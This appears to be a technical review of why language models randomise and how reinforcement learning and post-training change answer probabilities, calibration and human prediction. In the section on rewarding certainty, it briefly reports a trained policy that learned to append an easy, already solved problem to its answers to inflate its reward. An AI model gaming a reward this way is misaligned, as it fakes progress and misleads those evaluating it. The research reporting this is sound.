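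| | Policy plays A | Policy plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays Top | Opponent $30, policy $60 | Opponent $100, policy $30 |
| Opponent plays Bottom | Opponent $60, policy $30 | Opponent $30, policy $60 |

If the policy plays A with probability 0.7, the opponent expects 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 100 = $51 from Top and 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 = $51 from Bottom, and so can't gain by favouring either. In equilibrium, the opponent plays each action half the time, so the policy expects $45 from either A or B. The probability of 0.7 keeps the opponent indifferent, and it depends only on the opponent's prizes.

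In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six current language models play games of this form in both roles. In equilibrium, the opponent chooses each action half the time, however large the top prize is. But when the prize was eight times the base amount and the models reasoned before answering, models in that role chose the action that could win it in 95% to 99.7% of replies. Human players in an older experiment by Goeree and Holt did so 96% of the time.

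In a version with no such temptation, the models' pooled choices came out at about 50%, as equilibrium requires, but the models weren't randomising. Google's Gemma 4 chose whichever action came first in the prompt in all 1,440 of its replies. Because Foster had reversed the order in half the prompts, the probability averaged 0.5 even though it was close to 1 on every prompt. In all 16 of the Gemma 4 replies that Foster sampled and read for the unequal games, the model worked out the equilibrium and then argued for one action anyway, so ignorance of the theory does not explain this.

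The framing of the game also affects how models play. *Failure to Mix* (2025) rewrote a nearly identical game as a contest between a startup and a dominant company, and the models mostly stopped looking for the game-theoretic solution and responded erratically. Prompting can also help. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) has the model first write a random string and then derive its choice from it. In 100-game matches of rock-paper-scissors, this made the model's moves random enough to defend it against a strong opponent. A player who picks each move with probability one third breaks even on average against any opponent, even when the player is certain of the rules and payoffs.

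### Missing memory and hidden states

A random rule can also be best without an opponent, if the policy can't see which situation it is in. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example with two states that look identical to the policy. In the first state, action A earns a reward of R and leads to the second state, while action B loses R and leaves the state unchanged. In the second state, the roles of A and B are reversed. A policy that always plays A earns R at most once, then gets stuck and loses R at every step. Always playing B fails in the same way. A policy that chooses between A and B with equal probability at each step averages zero, so it beats both fixed rules by an amount that grows with R. A policy that can remember its last action does even better, because it can alternate between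 A and B and earn R at every step after the first.

Eysenbach and Levine describe a case in which the randomness does depend on a belief. A cookie is in one of two jars, and a searcher with no memory keeps looking until it finds the cookie. If the searcher looks in a jar with probability π each time, finding a cookie there takes 1/π looks on average. With a belief $p$ that the cookie is in jar A, the expected number of looks is

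$$\frac{p}{\pi_A}+\frac{1-p}{\pi_B}$$

and the minimum has probabilities proportional to the square roots of the beliefs. A searcher that looks in jar A 70% of the time is therefore behaving optimally if its belief in jar A is 84%. This takes 1.73 looks on average. Looking in jar A 84% of the time would take 2, and always looking in jar A might take forever. With memory, the searcher would look in A and then, if necessary, in B, which takes 1.16 looks and no randomness.

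Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that limited training data creates the same problem even when the agent can observe everything. They trained an agent to label pictures of clothing, letting it guess until it was right. The picture determines the label, but after a finite training set the agent can't be sure which labelling rule is correct, so the rule acts as a hidden state. Standard training produced an agent that repeated the same wrong guess on new pictures. Agents that guessed at random after a first mistake, or worked through the labels by elimination, did better. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a general entropy bonus can do arbitrarily badly in such problems, because it adds randomness without regard to where the agent is unsure. A good maze-solver, for example, would take the known route through familiar mazes and explore at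 random only in unfamiliar ones.

Within a response, a language model can use its earlier attempts to rule out answers. But when someone draws many independent samples and stops once a checker accepts one, the model can't use earlier samples this way, so a policy that spreads its probability over several answers would be useful. Ordinary RLVR doesn't reward this spread, because it rewards each sample separately.

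Hidden information affects a policy trained to imitate differently from one trained for reward. Tirumala and colleagues consider a policy that has to imitate several specialists without being told which task it faces. Under their KL objective, the best policy is a mixture of the specialists, weighted by each task's probability given the policy's observations. If 70% of the tasks call for A and 30% for B, it plays A 70% of the time. The 0.7 is the probability that the task calls for A. A policy trained for reward with the same information would always play A.

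### Robustness to an uncertain reward

Designers may also want randomness because they aren't sure that the reward is right. Eysenbach and Levine consider two actions with rewards of 2 and 1. After seeing the policy, an adversary picks a number $q$ between 0 and 1, which changes the rewards to $2-\ln q$ and $1-\ln(1-q)$. If the policy always plays the first action, the adversary sets $q=1$, and the policy gets 2. The policy with the highest worst-case average reward plays the first action with probability 0.73 and averages at least 2.31.

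This is also the policy that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus of strength 1, and Eysenbach and Levine prove that the two objectives are equivalent in general. Nobody could therefore tell from experiments on the finished policy whether its designers wanted exploration or robustness. The guarantee covers only this particular set of altered rewards. The 0.73 depends on how much the adversary may alter the rewards, and is not the probability that the first action is best.

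### Thompson sampling

Action probabilities equal beliefs in Thompson sampling, a method for choosing between options while learning about them that dates to a 1933 paper by William Thompson. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) defines the method as choosing each action with the current probability that it is optimal. The usual implementation draws one possible state of the world from the current beliefs and takes the action that would be best in that state.

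Suppose that treatment B is known to work for 10% of patients. Treatment A is newer, and the evidence gives a 70% chance that it works for 12% of patients and a 30% chance that it works for only 2%. Thompson sampling draws one of these two rates for A and chooses A if the rate is higher than B's, which happens with probability 0.7. But the chance that A works for the next patient is only 0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.02, or 9%, slightly lower than B's 10%. Thompson sampling still chooses A most of the time because trying it may lead to better choices later.

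*Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) states the belief precisely as the probability that an option has the largest expected reward. This equals the option's chance of success in the special case where exactly one answer is right and the right answer always earns the reward. A Thompson sampler with a 70% belief in answer A to a mathematics problem and a 30% belief in answer B would give A 70% of the time, so one could read its output probabilities directly as credences. But it would be right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, whereas always answering A would be right 70% of the time. Training that rewards each answer separately therefore pushes the policy away from Thompson sampling.

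Psychologists use the related term "probability matching" for choosing each option as often as it turns out to be correct. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) warns against confusing this with Thompson sampling. People often match probabilities even when it makes them do worse. Eysenbach and Levine cite a comparison in which Yale students nearly always matched probabilities, while rats almost always chose the likelier option.

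### Telling the sources apart

A single pair of probabilities isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but the cases respond differently to changes. The table gives the probability of A after each change in the examples above, assuming that every retrained policy reaches its optimum, except where training was unfinished.

| Why A has probability 0.7 | Change | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|
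| Entropy bonus, A earns slightly more | Halve β and retrain | 0.84 |
| Reference model's proportions, equal rewards | Halve β and retrain | 0.70 |
| Reference model favours A, B earns more | Halve β and retrain | 0.38 |
| Unfinished training | Train for longer | Moves towards 1 or 0 |
| Tie between correct answers, no penalty | Retrain from another starting point | Any value, same reward |
| Mixed strategy | Raise the opponent's $100 prize to $300 | 0.90 |
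| Search without memory | Add memory and a failed look in jar A | 0 |
| Thompson sampling | Report one success with treatment A | 0.93 |
| Temperature of 2 | Sample at a temperature of 1 | 0.84 |

Changing β leaves the second row at 0.70, so *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) proposes changing the rewards instead. If the reference proportions are 0.7 to 0.3 and β is 0.1, adding 0.085 to B's reward makes the two answers equally likely.

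Several of these tests require retraining, which outsiders usually can't do with a commercial model. Changing the prompt is easier, but the results are harder to interpret. A base model's predictions also shift when the prompt contains new evidence, so a shift alone does not establish Thompson sampling. A stricter test would check the size of the shift. By Bayes' rule, one success should raise the probability of A from 0.70 to 0.93, and one failure should lower it only to 0.68. Reversing the order of the options is a good first check, since that was enough to show that the 50% mix in Foster's experiment was only apparent.

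Randomness in a real policy can also come from several sources at once. A language model may start from a reference model's proportions, train with a small entropy bonus and stop before the optimum. If it then gives an output a probability of 0.7, that number has no single explanation.

### Randomness on request

Sometimes a user asks for randomness. Foster also gave the six models a task with no opponent, in which the prompt told them to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as 75%, and another letter otherwise. When the models reasoned first and the probabilities were unequal, four of them always chose the more likely letter, and the other two nearly always did.

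Showing the models their own earlier choices brought their proportions closer to the requested split but did not make the choices independent. When the prompt asked for an even split, five of the six models came within about five points of it, but they did so by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive choices. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter, which would happen in about 12 of 48 sequences if the choices were independent. A tool that returned random numbers worked much better, reducing the average error to between 0.9 and 3.0 percentage points. The tool supplies the randomness, so once its number is in the text, a model that follows its own rule for turning the number into a letter gives one letter a probability near 1, even though that letter appears in only 75% of runs.

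In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) put the randomness into the token probabilities themselves. They wanted models to handle requests such as "tell me a random city", where nobody can list the valid answers for a random number generator to pick from. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on prompts that asked for one random number from a named distribution. They trained on 24 families of distributions and held back 12 others for testing.

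One version of the training computes the correct probability for every next token. If the target gives "10" a probability of 0.5, "12" 0.2 and "20" 0.3, and each digit is a token, the first token should be "1" with probability 0.7 and "2" with probability 0.3. After "1", the next token should be "0" with probability 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The other version draws many numbers from the target and trains on them with ordinary cross-entropy. Both versions have the same optimum, by the argument about frequencies in text, and they performed about equally well in the experiments.

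Baldelli and colleagues tested the models by drawing 1,000 numbers per prompt and measuring the Wasserstein distance, which is the average gap between the sorted samples and the values that the target distribution would put in the same positions. They divided this by the width of the target's middle 90%. A model that always answered 0.5 when asked for a uniform number between 0 and 1 would score 0.28, and a perfect sampler would score close to zero. Training reduced the error by a median factor of two to four, including on the held-out families. The KL divergence from the correct next-token probabilities fell about tenfold. The distance measure is sensitive to extreme outputs. One untrained model answered a request for a small random count with a number around 10³¹, which dominated its score on that prompt.

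The training carried over to requests in ordinary language, though unevenly. Baldelli and colleagues counted how many first tokens it took to cover 90% of the probability on requests for random items such as names, cities and foods. For Qwen3-14B, the number rose from 3.5 to 536 with the first version of the training, and the share of distinct answers in 100 samples rose from 11% to 49%. Eight of the 12 models gave more varied answers under both versions, and eight scored higher on NoveltyBench, which rewards responses that are both different and good. GPT-OSS-20B also became more varied, but its NoveltyBench score fell from 3.8 to 2.2 because the quality dropped. When the models wrote multiple-choice questions, most of them spread the correct answers more evenly across positions, but seven produced fewer usable questions after the first version of the training.

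Raising the temperature would not have achieved the same thing. Even with the best temperature chosen for each prompt after the fact, only the smallest of the 12 original models beat both its trained versions. The trained models also predicted ordinary text about as well as before, so the training hadn't just flattened every distribution. It did make many of them worse at arithmetic word problems, perhaps because they had practised giving short answers without reasoning.

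Baldelli and colleagues call their result calibration, but they distinguish it from calibration about a model's knowledge. If a user asks a model to output A 70% of the time, the correct probability for A is 0.7 because that is what the user requested. This probability doesn't represent uncertainty about a fact, so a model could pass the test perfectly and still be badly overconfident about every factual question.

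## Answer probabilities after a chain of reasoning

A reasoning model writes out a chain of working before it answers, and this gives each answer two probabilities. The answer-token probability is the probability of the answer's tokens given the question and the chain already written. The answer frequency is the share of independent samples, each with its own chain, that end in that answer. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, connect the two with a sum over all possible chains $z$:

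$$m(a\mid x)=\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(a\mid x,z)$$

Here $\pi(z\mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes chain $z$ in response to question $x$, and $\pi(a\mid x,z)$ is the probability of answer token $a$ after that chain. $m(a\mid x)$ is the average of these answer-token probabilities, weighted by how often the model writes each chain. It equals how often the model would answer $a$ over a very large number of samples.

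Suppose seven of ten chains of reasoning settle on A and three on B, and each chain then gives its own answer a probability of 0.99 and the other answer 0.01. Any single response shows a probability of 0.99 for the answer it gives, but the average probability of A across the ten chains is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. Nearly all the randomness comes from which chain the model writes.

After a chain that ends "so it must be A", a good predictor of text should put nearly all its probability on A, even if the argument is bad. The 0.99 could be this kind of prediction. The ten chains rule out reading it as an estimate of the chance that A is right given the argument. Whichever answer is right, at most seven of the ten chains reach it, so an average confidence of 0.99 is at least 0.29 too high on this question.

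The frequency of 0.7 measures how often the model answers A when run repeatedly. It can be higher or lower than the chance that A is right. If every chain misreads the question in the same way, an answer can have a frequency of 1 and be wrong. If a model solves every problem in a test 70% of the time, an answer with a frequency of 0.7 on that test is always right. RLVR can also raise the frequency without any new evidence, as it did for "belt" in the fault-code example.

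Drawing more samples doesn't remove this problem. For a frequency of 0.7, going from ten samples to a hundred reduces the standard error from about 0.14 to about 0.05. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes majority voting as a Monte Carlo estimate of an answer distribution. That distribution is the model's own, so extra samples only give a more precise estimate of what the model tends to answer.

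The probability of a complete response, including its chain of reasoning, is a different quantity. Suppose ten chains with a probability of 0.06 each lead to A, and a single chain with a probability of 0.4 leads to B. The most probable response ends in B, although the model answers A 60% of the time. Some methods sharpen the distribution over complete responses, for instance by squaring their probabilities and rescaling. Here that would raise B's probability from 40% to 82%. Arzhantsev and colleagues sharpen the answer frequencies instead, and squaring and rescaling those raises A's probability from 60% to 69%. As the exponent increases, their method approaches majority voting.

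### How reasoning settles the last token

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence after RLVR as the average probability of the tokens in its final answer. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. In two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed, so it often had to guess.

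The answer-token probability had an AUROC of 0.72, the highest in the comparison. Separately trained classifiers reached at most 0.66, and the same model's stated confidence scored 0.50, no better than guessing. But the answer-token probability had an ECE of 0.36. The model got 63% of the answers right, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 0.99. Small differences, such as 0.99 against 0.999, can still help rank the answers.

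Damani and colleagues attribute the inflated probabilities to the model typically committing to an answer during its reasoning. This also fits their results on mathematics, where the ECE was 0.26 with 73% of answers correct. But commitment alone doesn't explain why the probabilities ranked answers so much better on HotpotQA than on mathematics, where the AUROC was only 0.52. One possible reason is that HotpotQA answers had to match the reference wording exactly. A model that was unsure how to phrase an answer would give its tokens lower probabilities and would also fail the match more often. In a mathematics solution, by contrast, the final number is usually copied from the line above.

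Reasoning has this effect even without RLVR. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven language models a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects, asking first for the answer alone and then for reasoning before the answer. All seven gave their chosen option a higher average probability after reasoning, and the increase was larger when the option was wrong. On questions where a model chose the same option both times, the ECE rose for every model, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. Accuracy on these questions is the same both times, so the rise in ECE comes entirely from the change in confidence.

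A chain of reasoning can raise an answer's probability even when it doesn't support that answer. In one example, a model was asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. In its reasoning, the model listed all four as symptoms, including bradycardia (a slow heartbeat), and then gave bradycardia as the answer. The answer was correct, and its probability was about ten percentage points higher than without the reasoning.

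*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) sampled 64 responses per question from a base model, looking for chains of reasoning that end in a less certain answer and that RLVR might reinforce. It found that the probability of the final decision token varied too little across responses. The paper concludes that RLVR can't improve calibration because it can only reinforce chains that already end in near-certainty. But more variety would probably not help, because a reward for correctness doesn't favour chains that end with appropriate uncertainty.

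### Agreement across samples

If the last token is so uninformative, agreement between samples might be a better guide. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared several measures of confidence on Qwen3-8B after 120 steps of GRPO on mathematics problems. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks and five sets of factual questions. Their token probability covers the whole response, including the reasoning, whereas Damani and colleagues measured the probability of the answer tokens.

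| Measure of confidence | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, facts | ECE, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | **0.904** | **0.129** | **0.739** | **0.322** |
| Token probability of the response | 0.843 | 0.172 | 0.717 | 0.559 |
| Probability of "True" when the model judges its own answer | 0.859 | 0.343 | 0.694 | 0.531 |
| Stated confidence | 0.723 | 0.339 | 0.612 | 0.612 |

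Agreement is best in every column, but token probability did better on some measures for two small benchmarks. It had an ECE of 0.066 against 0.181 for agreement on AMC 2024, which has 45 problems, and a higher AUROC on AIME 2025, which has 30. On the factual questions, agreement averaged 63% while only 31% of the answers were right, so the model often repeated the same false answer. Agreement still ranked these answers fairly well, but it was a poor estimate of their chance of being right.

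Generating ten samples also took almost nine times as long as generating one. Ni and colleagues' own method trains a small separate network to predict correctness from the model's hidden states. From a single response, it reached an AUROC of 0.896 and an ECE of 0.096 on mathematics. The hidden states from one response can therefore carry about as much information about correctness as ten samples, and the token probabilities don't show this information.

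Agreement doesn't always beat stated confidence. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three reasoning models on 17 tasks and found that agreement did worse than stated confidence at moderate numbers of samples. Agreement is a coarse measure with very few samples, since two answers can only match or differ. Ni and colleagues also ran their model without its extended thinking mode, which may explain part of the difference in results. Del and colleagues found that combining the two signals from two samples raised the AUROC by up to 12 points on average, and beat either signal alone even when that signal used many more samples.

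### Rewarding certainty itself

Since confident answers tend to be right more often, several groups have trained models to be confident without checking any answers. One version rewards each response with its own log-probability. The expected reward is then the negative of the entropy:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\pi(y)=-H(\pi)$$

Pretraining maximises a similar average, $\sum_w q(w)\ln p(w)$, but weights it by the frequencies $q$ in the data instead of the model's own probabilities. In the coin example, pretraining leads to a probability of 0.75 for "heads". The certainty reward is −0.562 at that probability, −0.056 at 0.99, and zero, its maximum, at 1. It would also be zero with probability 1 on "tails", because the formula includes neither the text nor the coin. The model is therefore rewarded simply for assigning a high probability to one answer.

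Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a different reward, which they call self-certainty. It is the average, over the $T$ tokens of a response, of the KL divergence from the uniform distribution $U$ to the model's next-token distribution $p_t$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_t)$$

This score depends heavily on how little probability the model gives to unlikely tokens, so it doesn't quite measure confidence in one token. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08. Probabilities of 0.4998, 0.4998, 0.0002 and 0.0002 score higher, at 3.22, although the model is evenly split between two tokens.

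Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with GRPO, using either correctness or self-certainty as the reward.

| Reward | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (writing code) | CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correctness | **82.6%** | **63.6%** | 8.5% | 34.1% |
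| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | **15.3%** | **41.6%** |

Rewarding a model for self-certainty worked nearly as well on mathematics as rewarding it for correct answers, and worked better on code, which neither run had trained on. Self-certainty rose under both rewards, for wrong answers as well as right ones, and it distinguished right answers from wrong ones best in the model trained on it.

### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

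A closely related reward, agreement with the majority of the model's own samples, shows how a model can improve without an answer key. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out the case of two possible answers and three samples per update. If $p$ is the frequency of answer A, its logit changes on average in proportion to

$$p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative below it, so the more probable answer keeps becoming more probable. In the ten-chain example, A's probability would rise from 0.7 towards 1 whether or not A is correct.

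If a test has 100 questions like this one and the more frequent answer is right on 80 of them, a single sample is right 62% of the time at first and 80% once that answer's frequency reaches 1 on every question. That answer's frequency goes from 10 points below its accuracy to 20 points above. The model has learned nothing about any of the questions, and accuracy rises only because it has stopped giving its less frequent answer. If the more frequent answer is right on only 40 questions, its frequency still goes to 1, but the accuracy of a single sample falls from 46% to 40%.

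Some of the early gains come from better-formed responses. Before training, the smaller model in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 0.2% on GSM8K because it answered chat-style prompts with gibberish. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested self-certainty and two entropy rewards in *No Free Lunch*, and attribute most of the early improvement to better instruction following. In most of their runs, accuracy rose for about 20 steps and then fell, eventually below its starting level. The models also used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a correction.

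Zhang and colleagues found little benefit for models that had already had instruction training. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports substantial gains for such models, so the early benefit may depend on the model and the set-up. It also reports that confidence in the last few tokens of a response correlated best with accuracy. Rewarding low entropy in those tokens pushes the model to change the probabilities that were most informative about accuracy.

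The later decline is better established. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025), average scores over 16 runs peaked around step 10 and then fell while entropy kept dropping. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested five certainty and agreement rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, tuning the settings for each. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

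He et al. also prove that, if the majority answer stays the same and every update strengthens it, the policy converges to the reference model conditional on giving that answer. This is another proper conditional distribution, but it is conditioned on the model's own most common answer rather than on the correct one. When they trained on 25 problems one at a time with an entropy reward, 22 runs only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether it was right or wrong.

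*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) gives direct evidence that wrong majority answers cause the collapse. The share of these answers grew before performance fell sharply, and training stayed stable when the researchers excluded them from the reward. Zhao and colleagues had found a different failure when they computed self-certainty with a fixed copy of the base model. The policy learned to append an easy, already solved problem to its answers, and accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current model prevented this in their run, but it still rewards confident mistakes as well as confident correct answers. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) tries to limit the damage by rewarding certainty only when comparisons with other responses support it, though it doesn't check the answer either.

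Stability also depends on the number of training problems. In He and colleagues' tests with the majority reward, runs on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable for 600 steps, but runs on 512 or more did not. Ding attributes this to the parameters that the problems share. With more problems, each one gets a smaller share of the updates, but they all still contribute to changes that shift every answer the same way, such as toward a particular number. A small shared bias can then grow before the individual answers settle, and in the extreme case the model gives the same answer to every problem. In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented this collapse.

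Better benchmark scores don't show that the confidence a model gained in training is justified. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong and trained on them with the majority reward. The samples converged on wrong answers, and after 100 steps none of the majority answers was correct. Accuracy on two competition benchmarks still went up.

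## Measured changes in prediction and calibration

After reward training, a model may predict text less well, its confidence may stop matching its accuracy, and it may stop assigning higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. These need separate measurements because a model can do badly on one and well on another.

### Predicting text

Researchers measure text prediction with perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss per token. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to guessing among ten equally likely tokens. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared the base models Llama 2 and OLMo, now several generations old, with their RLHF-trained chat versions. The RLHF models had higher perplexity than their base models on all nine collections of test text, which included Wikipedia, scientific papers, recent news and conversations with chat assistants.

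The base models predicted both Wikipedia and the assistant conversations better than the RLHF models did, even though the conversations are much closer to what RLHF trains a model to write. Li and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on text from each collection, using the ordinary next-token loss. The RLHF models still predicted the text less well, so a little more training wasn't enough to restore the predictive ability they had lost.

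The RLHF models gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9 on their own output. The base models' average was well below 0.7, both on their own output and on human-written text. On human-written text, the RLHF models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did. Their high confidence on their own output is not in itself an error, because any model that samples from its unmodified probabilities is calibrated about its own samples: if it gives a token a probability of 0.9, it will write that token 90% of the time.

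The RLHF models also repeated themselves across samples. Li and colleagues drew 100 responses to each of 80 prompts and found that, on average, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in 60% of a prompt's responses. About a quarter of the responses shared a phrase of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence. Base model responses shared long phrases much less often, even though the researchers had sampled those models more narrowly to match the RLHF models' overall variety of wording. The researchers suggest that the repeated phrases serve as an outline, since a model can write a long coherent text more easily if it can predict what it will write later. On this view, acting well and predicting arbitrary text conflict to some extent, though a comparison of a few model families can't show that the conflict is unavoidable.

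Training changed how the models ranked tokens, which sharpening the probabilities alone would not do. Li and colleagues measured this with passages whose final word is hard to guess without reading the whole passage. They counted how many wrong tokens each model ranked above the right one. After training, the average rose from 7.6 to 10.0 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Adjusting the temperature can't undo this change because it doesn't alter the ranking.

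Later work extends these findings to other kinds of training. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that the base model's original solutions to test problems, both right and wrong, became less probable during RLVR. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) had base and post-trained models continue the same human-written passages. The base models' continuations were closer to human text, and the better AI-text detectors flagged them much less often.

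### Predicting what people do

The largest recent test is in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), which assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. A model reads a transcript up to the point where a participant responds, and its score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual response, so lower is better. In the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, the base model predicted the responses better than its post-trained version in almost every comparison.

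The average differences are small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but they have grown over time. In the Qwen family, the difference for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving.

Binz and colleagues also checked whether the post-trained models were simply too certain. If so, their most likely response would have matched the participant's at least as often as the base model's did. It matched less often, so training must also have changed which responses the models gave the highest probability.

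In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted more than 10,000 human decisions. In bargaining, persuasion and other games with several rounds, the base models outperformed their post-trained counterparts by nearly ten to one. The post-trained models did better on one-shot textbook games, choices between lotteries, and the first round of the longer games. The researchers conclude that post-training shifts predictions towards what game theory recommends. This improves predictions when people play that way and worsens them once people start to reward or punish each other for earlier moves.

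Further training can also make a model better at predicting people. Centaur, which researchers fine-tuned on an earlier and smaller set of these experiments, predicted responses in new experiments better than its base model by 0.28 standard deviations. It was trained on real human choices, so the loss favoured matching their frequencies. Because Centaur was trained only to predict, the result doesn't show that one model can be both a good assistant and a good predictor.

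### Confidence and accuracy

Early evidence on calibration came from multiple-choice tests, in which a single token gives the answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports a quick experiment with a model trained by RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model looked badly miscalibrated, but sampling at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tasks. The paper warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that adjusting the temperature couldn't fix.

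OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the ECE was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it. The report's plot includes the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one, so an ECE of 0.074 could mean that the probability of the chosen answer is about 15 percentage points too high. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer 0.95 and is right 80% of the time. The other three options get about 0.017 each, and each is right in about 6.7% of cases. The gap is 0.15 for the chosen answer and 0.05 for each of the others, which averages 0.075.

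Overconfidence differs between models as well as between stages of training. According to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4's answers to US medical licensing questions were right 93% of the time when their average probability was 0.96. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed Llama 3.1 8B through the stages that turn it into Tülu 3. They asked each version 22,267 factual questions and counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

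| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that confident errors became 13.7 times as common. Much of this increase occurred because the model gave confident answers 4.2 times as often. Most confident answers were right, but their error rate rose by a factor of 3.3. If the probabilities were calibrated, at most 5% of confident answers would be wrong, and only the base model met this standard. Supervised fine-tuning had already quadrupled confident errors before DPO and RLVR, and RLVR added fewer than DPO did.

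Across five other pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, confident errors rose between 10-fold and 35-fold. In a separate test by Huang and colleagues, the base version of Mistral-7B made 63 confident errors, while the instruction-tuned version made 1,630 when prompted in the chat format and 864 when prompted without it. Removing the chat format thus eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral-7B, about two thirds for Qwen3-8B, and about 85% for Llama 3 8B. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the networks, but these figures suggest that the chat format accounts for about half or more of it.

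The paper's absolute numbers also need some caution because two of its tables disagree about the same models. In one table, instruction tuning lowers Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52% to 42%, but in the other it raises accuracy on both sets of questions. Both tables show large increases in ECE.

In a longer experiment, Huang and colleagues gave Mistral-7B ten passes through the same preference data with DPO. The ECE rose from 0.28 after one pass to 0.41 after ten, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. DPO always rewards widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so they tried a version that stops rewarding this beyond a limit. Accuracy then stayed at 47.6%, but the ECE still rose to 0.36.

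### Calibration over meanings

For open-ended questions, the probability of one token isn't enough to measure a model's confidence in an answer, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. They measured confidence as the share of responses in the largest group. They call a model semantically calibrated if this share matches how often the most common answer is right.

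Nakkiran and colleagues also offer a theory of why pretraining should produce this kind of calibration, although its loss is defined only over tokens. Suppose a model's most common answer gets 70% of the probability on some group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of every phrasing of that answer, so that the total is 0.6, would reduce the average loss per question from 0.696 to 0.673, ignoring the choice of wording. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its loss. They then assume that training a base model well already makes all the improvements that are easy for the model to learn.

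To make such an adjustment, the network has to change its probabilities from the first token of the response. It therefore has to estimate, before it writes anything, how likely it is to give each answer, but it doesn't have to identify the right one. So the theory predicts that a base model will be calibrated on questions where it can easily make this estimate.

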